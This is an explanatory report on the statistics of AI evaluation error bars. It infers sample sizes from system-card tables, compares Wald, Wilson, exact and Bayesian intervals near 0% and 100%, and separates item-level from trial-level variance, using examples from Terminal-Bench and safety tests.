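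Another table in the paper gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%. This looks like a typo, because Miller lists the difference between the models as 3.1 points, which fits 86.7%. A score of 87.7% would give a standard error of 2.6, making the mismatch worse.

Miller posted the paper in November 2024 and has not posted another version, so there is no later table to compare. The failures don't affect Miller's formulas, which are correct, because the numbers are only illustrative. They show how easily even a paper about error bars can end up with a small inconsistency in a table.

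### A doubling in a real system card

The same calculation on a real table can reveal part of a developer's method. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how often its models respond harmlessly to harmful requests. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, but Anthropic does not say how many there are. One set of results comes from the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the models, without any standing instructions from Anthropic. The table shows the implied sample sizes for the four older models, assuming that the error bars are 95% intervals and the results are independent and pass-or-fail (own arithmetic).

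| Model | Harmless responses | Half-width | Implied sample size | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.21 | 24,600–27,200 | On |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.20 | 25,800–28,600 | On |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.16 | 49,700–56,500 | On and off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.15 | 51,400–58,900 | On and off |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 seem to have about twice as many results as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (The row for Fable 5.1 itself, with a half-width of 0.73, implies a far smaller sample and fits neither group.)

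The last column shows the reason for the difference. Thinking is a setting in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic combines the results with thinking on and off if users can choose the setting, and otherwise reports only the results with thinking on. According to the Sonnet 5 card, it combines both settings for the Sonnet and Opus models and uses only thinking for the Mythos and Fable models. If every model answers the full set of requests once under each setting, the Sonnet and Opus models have exactly twice as many results as the Mythos and Fable models.

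Three more models in the Sonnet 5 card follow the pattern. The bar for Mythos Preview implies 25,400 to 27,600 results, the bar for Opus 4.8 implies 52,100 to 61,000, and the bar for Sonnet 4.6 implies 47,100 to 55,100. The same number of results per setting, between 26,000 and 27,200, would account for all seven models (own arithmetic, assuming the set of requests did not change between the cards).

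Opus 5 allows a more direct test, because its available settings depend on where people use it. According to the Opus 5 card, the model always thinks before it answers on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. It scores 98.54% ± 0.14 there, which implies 26,200 to 30,400 results, about half as many as on the API (own arithmetic). This makes it unlikely that Anthropic simply wrote more requests for some models than for others.

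One score does not fit, Fable 5's 99.54% ± 0.07 on claude.ai. It implies 30,900 to 42,100 results, which is too many for one setting and too few for two. The discrepancy is small, since 26,500 results would give a half-width of 0.08, but rounding doesn't explain it.

### Checking the pattern against known counts

The doubling would appear even if the bars were standard errors, because every implied sample size would shrink by the same factor of 3.84. A reader needs a test with a known count to find out which kind of bar Anthropic prints. The Opus 5 card describes one where a simulated user tries to draw the model into election-related misuse over a whole conversation. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios ten times each, for 120 conversations.

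In the Fable 5.1 card, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 88% (± 6%) of these conversations. With 120 conversations, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% half-width is 5.8, so the bar is a 95% interval. Opus 5 scored 91% (± 4%) on the API and 91% (± 5%) on claude.ai. At that score, the 95% half-width is 3.6 points for 240 conversations and 5.1 for 120, which matches the reported bars if the API result combines two settings. All nine bars in that table match the calculated half-widths, using 240 conversations for combined results and 120 for the others (own arithmetic, treating the conversations as independent).

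A related test with single requests confirms the doubling without any error bar. On the API, Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the test's 300 harmless questions about elections. One refusal in 300 would be 0.33%, so the smallest count that fits is one in 600. On claude.ai, which has only one setting, the printed rate is 0.33%.

Anthropic used to publish separate results with and without extended thinking. The August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 lists 98.45% ± 0.46 without it, 99.06% ± 0.36 with it and 98.76% ± 0.29 overall. These bars imply sample sizes of about 2,770, 2,760 and 5,590 (own arithmetic).

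The same pattern appears at a much smaller scale in the Fable 5.1 card's test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. On the API, the three models that always think scored 54% to 60% with half-widths of 14 points, which together imply 46 to 50 conversations. Opus 5 scored 69% ± 9 and Sonnet 5 scored 63% ± 10, which together imply 91 to 99 (own arithmetic). On claude.ai, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both scored 90%, but the half-width is 9 points for Opus 5, which has one setting there, and 6 for Sonnet 5, which has two.

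A natural guess is 50 conversations per setting, which would mean 100 for Sonnet 5, just outside the range. The formula gives a half-width of 9.46 points for 63% of 100 conversations, which rounds to 9 instead of 10. Many statistics programs divide by n − 1 instead of n and replace 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for the spread being an estimate. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 results and 1.98 for 100. With these changes the half-width is 9.63, which rounds to 10, and all five API results fit 50 or 100 conversations exactly. The same version explains a half-width of 0.66 points for one failure in 300 election requests, where the simpler formula gives 0.65 (own arithmetic). It is therefore worth trying this version before calling a near miss a mismatch.

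The doubling also affects comparisons between models. Opus 5's bar on harmful requests is narrower because the model gave more answers, probably to the same requests. A request that is difficult for a model with thinking on may well be difficult with thinking off, so the second answer adds less information than a new request would. The printed bars are calculated as if the two answers were independent, which makes the Opus and Sonnet results look about 1.4 times as precise as the Fable and Mythos results. The real advantage in precision is probably smaller for performance on new requests.

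## Scores near 0% or 100% and small samples

Statisticians call the interval used so far, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the Wald interval. It is unreliable when a model passes or fails almost every item. Such scores are common in safety evaluations, where developers hope for 0% or 100%. Other formulas handle these scores better, but they give different error bars, so a reader who knows only the Wald formula could think the developer made a mistake.

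### How the Wald interval fails

If a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 50 requests, the failure rate is 4% and the standard error is 2.8 points. The Wald interval then runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate cannot be negative. If the model gives no harmful answers, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, even though 50 requests cannot prove that the model never fails.

Both faults occur because the standard error depends on the true failure rate, which is unknown, and the Wald formula uses the observed rate instead. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would have no failures in 50 requests about 13% of the time, and the formula would then use zero as its failure rate.

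*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that a CLT-based interval extends below 0% or above 100% when the rate of the rarer outcome is below z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of results and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With at least 14 results, one, two or three failures always push the 95% interval outside that range and four never do, whether the test has 50 items or 50,000 (own arithmetic).

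### Three other formulas

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It contains every possible true rate θ for which the observed rate p lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p. The ends of the interval are the two solutions of

(p − θ)² = z² × θ(1 − θ)/n.

For k failures in n results, the solutions are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

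The midpoint of this interval is the pass rate after adding about two passes and two failures to the data, so it is closer to 50% than the observed rate. The interval always stays between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which many programs label "exact", uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the true rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. Software finds both ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1:

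lower end = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), upper end = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

When a sample has no failures, the lower end of the interval for the failure rate is 0. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wide.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

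The table applies the four formulas to 50 results (own arithmetic, assuming independent results).

| Formula | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −1.43% to 9.43% | 36.14% to 63.86% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.13% | 1.10% to 13.46% | 36.64% to 63.36% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.11% | 0.49% to 13.71% | 35.53% to 64.47% |
| Beta, all rates equally plausible | 0.05% to 6.98% | 1.23% to 13.46% | 36.60% to 63.40% |

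In the middle of the scale, the formulas differ by about a point at most. For 2 failures in 50, the Wald interval's upper end is four points lower than in the other three intervals, which is a more serious fault than its negative lower end. Cutting off the negative part would not raise the upper end.

The Bayesian interval also depends on the prior. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a NIST technical note, lists several standard priors, including the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. For 0 failures in 50, the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper end of the interval from 7.0% to 4.9% (own arithmetic).

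### Recognising a formula from its shape

The shape of a printed interval helps to identify the formula. Equal distances on both sides of the score suggest a Wald interval or a standard error. Unequal distances suggest a Wilson, exact or Bayesian interval, or a percentile bootstrap. The percentile bootstrap resamples the results many times, recalculates the score each time and keeps the middle 95% of the scores. With 2 failures in 50, it gives an interval of 0% to 10% for the failure rate (own arithmetic). Both ends are multiples of 2 points because each of the 50 results counts for 2 points. With no failures, every resample is the same, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

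An interval's shape doesn't help at a score of exactly 50%, where all of these intervals are symmetric. Shape can also mislead if a developer calculates an asymmetric interval and prints half its width after a plus-or-minus sign. The Wilson interval for 2 of 50 would then be reported as 4% ± 6.2, and a reader who mistook this for a Wald interval would infer 38 results instead of 50 (own arithmetic).

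If a report gives both ends of an interval, a reader can test for the Wilson formula directly. Solving the equation above for n gives

n = z² × θ(1 − θ)/(p − θ)²,

where θ is one end of the interval. The two ends of a Wilson interval must give the same sample size. For 2 of 50, both give 50. The ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval give 15 and 48, so it cannot be a Wilson interval (own arithmetic).

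Before concluding that an error bar doesn't match the reported sample size, a reader should recompute it as a standard error, as a Wald interval with and without small-sample corrections, and as Wilson, exact, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals. The software package by Chandrahas offers both the percentile bootstrap and a version that corrects for bias and skew.

### Impossible and missing bars in the Fable 5.1 card

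Several error bars in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 extend below 0% or above 100%. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% (± 0.15%) of harmful requests about child safety, so the bar reaches 100.05%. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.01% (± 0.02%) of harmless requests about disordered eating, so the bar reaches −0.01%. In the two tables that contain these results, 13 of the 36 results are exactly 0% or 100%, and none of those 13 has an error bar.

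Both features point to the Wald formula. With the small-sample corrections, it also reproduces the half-width of 0.66 points for Mythos 5.1's one failure in 300 harmful election requests. The half-width would be 0.90 points with the Wilson formula, 0.92 with the exact formula and 0.50 with a percentile bootstrap (own arithmetic).

For rare failures, a Wald bar also shows how many failures there were, even if the developer does not give the number of items. The half-width divided by the failure rate is close to 1.96/√k, so

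k ≈ (1.96 × failure rate/half-width)².

Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) on child safety. Allowing for rounding, this implies between 1.4 and 2.0 harmful answers, so the model gave two, out of about 1,900. Its score on claude.ai, 99.98% (± 0.05%), implies one harmful answer out of 4,000 to 4,360. The disordered-eating result for Opus 5 implies one, two or three refusals. These counts are this report's own calculations and assume 95% Wald intervals and independent results.

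Leaving out the bar at 0% and 100% is better than printing "± 0%", but readers may take a perfect score as certain, and comparisons can be misleading. Mythos 5.1 had one failure in 300 election requests, and its printed bar extends to a failure rate of 1.0%. Claude Fable 5 had no failures in 300, and its exact interval extends to 1.2%. A reader who compared these upper limits would conclude that the evidence of a low failure rate was stronger for the model that failed. The exact interval for one failure extends to 1.8%, above the 1.2% for no failures (own arithmetic).

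The test of conversations about suicide and self-harm is much smaller. The error bars in that table imply 50 conversations per setting. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 100% of them on claude.ai, which is the "0 of 50" case from the table above, so its true rate of inappropriate responses could be as high as 7.1%. Fable 5.1 scored 94% (± 7%), a range that extends to an impossible 101%. For three failures in 50, the exact interval runs from 83.5% to 98.7% (own arithmetic). The two models' exact intervals overlap, and it is hard to tell how wide they are from the printed figures.

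### Zero failures and the rule of three

After zero failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

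For 50 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%, but the exact interval in the table above gives 7.1%. They differ because the rule is one-sided and puts the whole 5% risk of error above the limit, while a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there. The approximation for the two-sided limit is 3.7/n. A reader checking a printed limit needs to try both approximations.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the one-sided formula to calculate how many failure-free trials a safety claim needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 such trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

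Many safety tests are much smaller than that. In the Fable 5.1 card, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 scenarios with known software flaws and got no working exploits, which gives an upper limit of 11.7% on the success rate. The attacker also got no useful information for any of 100 harmful queries, for an upper limit of 3.0% (both limits are own arithmetic, treating scenarios and queries as independent). The true success rates may be lower, but tests of this size cannot rule out rates up to these limits.

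The choice of n matters as much as the formula. Another tester, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything that attackers could use as a weapon. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.045%, but many prompts may have been variations of the same attack. The same problem affects OpenAI's test of assistants, in which none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Counting emails gives an upper limit of 0.018% per email. Counting the 100 sessions gives a safer upper limit of 3% on the share of sessions with at least one successful attack (own arithmetic).

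Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to the kind of situation tested. *R-BED* requires trials drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so they do not sample ordinary use, and future attackers may try things the red-teamers did not.

If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will find nothing 99% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the model from a perfectly safe one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for a given safety threshold and maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The scoring rule can also matter, because a stricter grader that flags borderline answers will find more events to count.

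Drug regulators face a similar difficulty with side effects that never occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, and regulatory guidance uses it to assign a frequency to some of these side effects. This can overstate the frequency, because a small trial gives a high upper limit even if the side effect is very rare.

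### How often small-sample intervals miss

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller's recommendations for AI evaluations also rely on the CLT, but Bowyer and colleagues argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known pass rates to see how often different intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers.

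With 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even with very few items. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Wald interval's coverage can fall well below the 92.5% average when the true pass rate is near 0% or 100%. With 100 items and a true pass rate of 50%, the interval contains the true rate 94.3% of the time. With a true rate of 95%, it does so only 87.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the Wilson interval (own arithmetic). Nearly all the Wald misses at 95% occur when the model fails two items or fewer, because the interval is then so short that it lies entirely above the true rate.

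Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's pass rate. For comparisons between models, related questions and scores such as F1, they prefer Bayesian methods, which were more reliable than the alternatives in their simulations. Bayesian intervals take longer to calculate, but the slowest of their calculations took a fifth of a second. The intervals also depend on the prior. When the researchers generated data from pass rates that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals could become too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald intervals.

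A later simulation study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), supports part of this advice. It tested methods for 15 to 100 items on simulated data and on small samples from real benchmark results. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items. The two studies disagree about how to compare two models on the same items. Arawjo found that an adjusted Wald interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster, and that the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

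### When the choice of formula stops mattering

Bowyer and colleagues do not name a sample size above which the Wald interval is safe, because it depends on the situation. Lu finds that the better formulas give similar results above about 40 trials, but advises caution with the Wald interval even for fairly large samples. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) compared 55 formulas in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* and found substantial bias in the Wald interval even with 32 expected successes. For a fixed expected number of successes, a larger sample made the bias slightly worse, so the count of the rarer outcome matters more than the number of items.

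Checking a printed half-width is less demanding, because the formulas only need to agree to the last printed digit. With 100 results and at least 10 of each outcome, the half-widths of the Wald, Wilson and exact intervals differ by at most about half a point, which is usually close enough for bars printed in whole points. With 1,000 results and at least 100 of each outcome, they differ by about 0.05 points, which is usually close enough for bars printed to one decimal place (own arithmetic). The last digit can still differ when a value is close to a rounding boundary.

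A large test with few failures does not meet this standard. For 10 failures in 1,000 results, the half-widths are 0.62 points for Wald, 0.64 for Wilson and 0.68 for the exact formula. A reader who applied the Wald formula to the exact formula's error bar would infer about 830 results and might wrongly suspect that the developer had dropped some items. If the report prints the two ends of the interval, the choice of formula still matters at higher failure counts, because the Wilson interval is not centred on the observed rate. For 100 failures in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 8.3% to 12.0% and the Wald interval from 8.1% to 11.9%, although the two are almost equally wide (own arithmetic).

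The choice of formula barely affects the implied sample sizes for Anthropic's harmful-request scores on the API. Each of the four older models had more than 700 failures, and switching from the Wald to the exact formula would change the half-widths by only about 0.002 points (own arithmetic). For the suicide conversations and the near-perfect child-safety scores, a reader needs to know the formula before drawing conclusions from the width of an error bar.

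## Repeated runs of the same items

Developers often run a model on each item several times and average the results. This adds trials but no items, and the binomial standard error formula takes only one sample size. A reader who finds 66 tasks and 660 trials in a system card can therefore calculate several standard errors for the same score, and some may be more than three times as large as others.

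### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model attempts each of n items K times, and let pᵢ be its chance of passing item i. The overall pass rate p is the average of these chances. Results vary for two reasons. The model's attempts at a given item are random, which contributes the within-item variance

W = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The items also differ in difficulty, which contributes the between-item variance

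B = average of (pᵢ − p)².

W and B sum to the binomial variance, p(1 − p). W is the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ². The average of pᵢ is p and the average of pᵢ² is p² + B, so W = p − p² − B.

### Three standard errors for one score

The fixed-item standard error covers only the randomness of the attempts. Each result on item i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the variances of all nK results add up to nKW. The score is the number of passes divided by nK, and dividing a number by nK divides its variance by (nK)². This leaves

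fixed-item standard error = √(W/(nK)).

The pooled-trial standard error is the binomial formula with nK as the sample size:

pooled-trial standard error = √(p(1 − p)/(nK)) = √((W + B)/(nK)).

The item-sampling standard error treats the score as an average of n item scores. These differ by B because some items are harder, and by W/K because K attempts leave some randomness in each item's score. Dividing by n gives

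item-sampling standard error = √(B/n + W/(nK)) = √((W + KB)/(nK)).

The three squared standard errors have the common denominator nK and numerators W, W + B and W + KB, so the standard errors always go from smallest to largest in that order. They are equal only if every item has the same pass rate. With a single run, the pooled-trial and item-sampling errors are the same.

For example, if a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 items and a 30% chance of passing each of another 50, its overall pass rate is 60%, W is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, and B is 0.3² = 0.09. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points, calculated for this report.

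| Trials per item | Fixed-item | Pooled-trial | Item-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 2.19 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 3.02 |

With more trials, the fixed-item and pooled-trial errors shrink towards zero, but the item-sampling error never falls below 3 points, because there are still only 100 items. Miller warns against the pooled-trial error because answers to the same question are not independent.

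Readers of a system card rarely know W and B, but they can use the score and the two counts to bound the standard errors. The fixed-item error lies between zero and the pooled-trial error. The item-sampling error lies between the pooled-trial error and √(p(1 − p)/n), the binomial standard error of a single run. If OpenAI did run its 322 virology questions five times, the item-sampling error for Astra's score is between 1.2 and 2.8 points. A reported standard error clearly above the single-run figure does not match any of the three formulas.

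Developers have the results for each item, so they can make much better estimates. They can estimate the item-sampling error by dividing the standard deviation of the items' average scores by √n, as Miller recommends. To estimate W, they multiply each item's observed pass rate by its failure rate, average the products across items, and multiply that average by K/(K − 1), because using only a few attempts per item understates the variance. To estimate B, they subtract W/K from the variance of the item averages.

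The subtraction matters when K is small. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem. Without a correction for the small number of answers, the estimates had a relative error of about 70%, even when Wang enlarged the sample to 2,000 problems by resampling. Adding problems does not remove the bias, because it is present in every problem.

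### The standard deviation across whole runs

Some reports give a fourth quantity, the standard deviation of the scores from whole runs, which describes how much a single run's score varies. Its expected size is about √(W/n), or 3.87 points in the example, however many runs there are. Dividing it by √K gives the fixed-item error of the average, which is 1.73 points for five runs. A label such as "± 3.9 over five runs" could therefore describe the same data as "± 1.7". In the example, the standard deviation is larger than the item-sampling error of 3.46 points, even though it includes no variation between items.

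A standard deviation from a handful of runs is very uncertain. If the true value is 3.87 points, the estimate from five runs will fall between 1.3 and 6.5 points 95% of the time (own arithmetic, assuming normally distributed run scores). Wang simulates five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success. Estimates of run-to-run variance from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual questions. The 50% chance of success favours the question-level method, and at 90% the ratio would be about 33 (own arithmetic). Even then, when the results for each item are available, using them to estimate the fixed-item error is much better than using the totals alone.

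One advantage of the totals is that they include disturbances that affect a whole run. Infrastructure errors are a possible source. In an engineering post about an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reports that such errors made as many as 6% of tasks fail in its own setup. If a faulty server affects many tasks in one run and none in the next, the results within a run are no longer independent, and √(W/n) underestimates the standard deviation across runs. A standard deviation well above √(W/n) across many runs is a sign of this.

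### How much repetition can help

Miller works out the benefit of repeated trials for a test whose items have pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With K trials per item, the variance of the score is

(1 + 2/K)/3

times the variance with one trial. Two trials remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. No number of trials can remove more than two thirds, so the standard error can fall by at most 42%.

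The pooled-trial formula shows a much larger gain because it divides the variance by K. In Miller's example, ten trials per item reduce the item-sampling variance to 40% of its single-trial value, but they reduce the pooled-trial variance to 10%. The pooled-trial standard error is therefore half what it should be for new items (own arithmetic).

Repeated runs may reduce the variance less on real tests. Wang models the items' pass rates as Beta(p, 1 − p), which places many items near 0% or 100% and relatively few in the middle. Under this distribution, the between-item variance is half of p(1 − p) whatever the score, so repetition can remove at most half of the variance. Wang finds that this distribution fits the observed pass rates well, and that better language models tend to have more polarised results.

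The study by Zhou and colleagues implies that an even larger share of the variance lies between problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the same problems, which puts the share at three quarters (own arithmetic). Repeated runs could then remove only the remaining quarter. The study used a fairly low temperature, which probably contributed to the large share.

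Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model's answers vary less, because the variance can move from the attempts to the items. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below it becomes 0%. The between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated trials can no longer reduce the variance. Wang observed something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance in comparisons between models came from the attempts, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total stayed about the same.

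### What a bootstrap resamples

Some developers use a bootstrap instead of a formula, and the width of the interval depends on what they resample. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, January 2025) reports intervals for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. By default, OpenAI keeps the set of problems fixed and resamples only the model's attempts.

If a problem has five attempts, each round of a bootstrap over attempts draws five results at random from those five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Every round uses the same problems, so the bootstrap gives a fixed-item interval.

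OpenAI warns in the card that the method can understate uncertainty for very small datasets, because it does not capture all the variation between problems. The warning is correct, but the method also understates uncertainty for larger datasets. A larger dataset reduces the fixed-item and item-sampling errors in the same proportion, so the bootstrap interval is still too narrow for new problems by the same factor, although the absolute gap is smaller.

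OpenAI also warns that the bounds can be too tight when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem will pass all five attempts 77% of the time, and five identical results add nothing to the bootstrap's spread. On average, a bootstrap with K attempts per problem reproduces (K − 1)/K of the true within-item variance. The interval is typically about 11% too narrow with five attempts and 29% too narrow with two, and it has zero width with one (own arithmetic).

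In the example with 100 items and five trials, a bootstrap could produce any of the following standard errors (own arithmetic):

| What the developer redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Attempts within each item | 1.5 |
| All 500 trials from one pool | 2.2 |
| Items, keeping all attempts at each | 3.5 |
| Items, then attempts within each | 3.8 |

Resampling the items with all their attempts gives the item-sampling error. Resampling the attempts as well counts their randomness nearly twice, so the last figure is slightly too large.

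Arawjo found that some of Anthropic's results were labeled as bootstrap sampling within problems, which seems to be the same procedure as OpenAI's. If so, those error bars should be narrower than the pooled-trial formula predicts, and the difference would not be a mistake.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives 95% bootstrap intervals for a behaviour audit based on about 4,150 simulated investigations per model. Two AI investigators each used every scenario once, so there were about 2,075 scenarios. Anthropic does not specify whether the bootstrap resamples investigations or scenarios. Resampling scenarios would make the interval up to 1.4 times as wide as resampling investigations would, depending on how often the two investigations of a scenario agree (own arithmetic).

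OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra card uses Wilson intervals instead of a bootstrap for at least one repeated evaluation, the sandbagging test with three samples per question, so the description in the o3-mini card is not a reliable guide to OpenAI's error bars in 2026. If OpenAI pooled the samples, the correct interval for new questions could be up to 1.7 times as wide as the reported one (own arithmetic, using the standard error).

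### Two standard errors in one system card

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 engineering and science tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% with 10 trials per task. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored 55.8%, 52.3% and 42.0% with 15 trials per task. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model.

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, both with 10 trials per task, and Opus 5 scored 29.0% with 12. The number of trials is similar, but here Anthropic gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

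For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the pooled-trial formula gives 1.90 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.57 to 1.59 for the other models. These values match the printed range if Anthropic rounded 1.90 up to 2. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the same formula gives 1.57 to 1.89 points, which is less than half the printed value in most cases (own arithmetic). The two sets of error bars therefore seem to come from different formulas.

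Anthropic offers another explanation. It describes the science tasks as strongly bimodal, with a given model solving two thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks rather than variation between runs. This describes item-sampling error well, and the numbers support it. Given those pass rates, the item-sampling error for Fable 5.1 must be between 2.9 and 5.3 points (own arithmetic, from the smallest and largest spread that fits the score). Wang's model, in which half of the variance lies between tasks, gives 3.8 to 4.4 points for the three models.

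The explanation does not account for the smaller errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If those were also item-sampling errors, all 66 tasks would need nearly the same pass rate. Even if the 2-point error for Mythos 5.1 was 2.05 before rounding, the tasks' true pass rates could have a standard deviation of only about 7 points around the average of 61%. The expected number of tasks with ten successes in ten runs would then be less than one, and the expected number with ten failures would be close to zero (own arithmetic).

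That is hard to reconcile with the announcement of version 4.0 on the Terminal-Bench website, which describes the tasks as varying widely in difficulty. The developers had also removed two tasks because the latest models solved them in all five attempts.

### Testing the explanation on public results

Pass rates for each task would settle the question. The platform Harbor lists them for an earlier version of the benchmark. On one task involving a random sampling method, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60% of five trials and GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 100%. One task is too few to determine how 66 others vary, but the public leaderboard for version 4.0 allows an indirect test.

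Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists 23 results on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, with margins that reflect "run-to-run variance". Fable 5.1, for example, scored 57.9% ± 3.8. According to Anthropic, the leaderboard uses five trials per task, or 330 in all. With 330 trials, the pooled-trial standard error for that score would be 2.7 points. All 23 margins are wider than the corresponding pooled-trial error. A fixed-item standard error is never wider than the pooled-trial error, so the margins cannot be fixed-item standard errors, but they could be the half-widths of 95% fixed-item intervals.

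On that reading, the margins imply that about 50% of the variance for the typical model lies within tasks and the rest between tasks. The within-task share ranges from 28% for GPT-6 Astra to 76% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are our own calculations and assume 330 trials per model. The typical value agrees with Wang's model.

The margins could also be standard deviations across the five runs, but this is less likely, because standard deviations from only five runs would vary much more from model to model than these margins do. If they were, the margins would be 2.24 times the fixed-item standard error instead of 1.96 times, and the shares within tasks would be lower, ranging from 21% to 58%. On either reading, the tasks differ far too much for margins of 1.6 to 2 points to be item-sampling errors.

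With the leaderboard's shares, the item-sampling errors for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Anthropic's own test would be 4.4 to 5.0 points, and the fixed-item errors would be 0.9 to 1.1 points (own arithmetic). The printed values fit neither range, so the pooled-trial formula is the best remaining explanation. Miller published the warning against that formula in 2024, while working at Anthropic.

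Anthropic's error bars for the science tasks include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but those on the public leaderboard do not fully include it. The benchmark's developers write in their announcement on the Terminal-Bench website that each model had three trials per task, which makes 210 trials per model. On the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, all 17 error bars in the overall ranking equal the pooled-trial standard error for 210 trials, to the last printed digit (own arithmetic).

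The table compares the four error bars for Fable 5.1. The last three columns give our own calculations of the standard error under each formula, assuming half of the variance lies between tasks.

| Source | Benchmark | Score | Trials per task | Printed bar | Fixed-item | Pooled-trial | Item-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 15 | 1.6–2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
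| Snorkel AI | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 10 | 3.5–4.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
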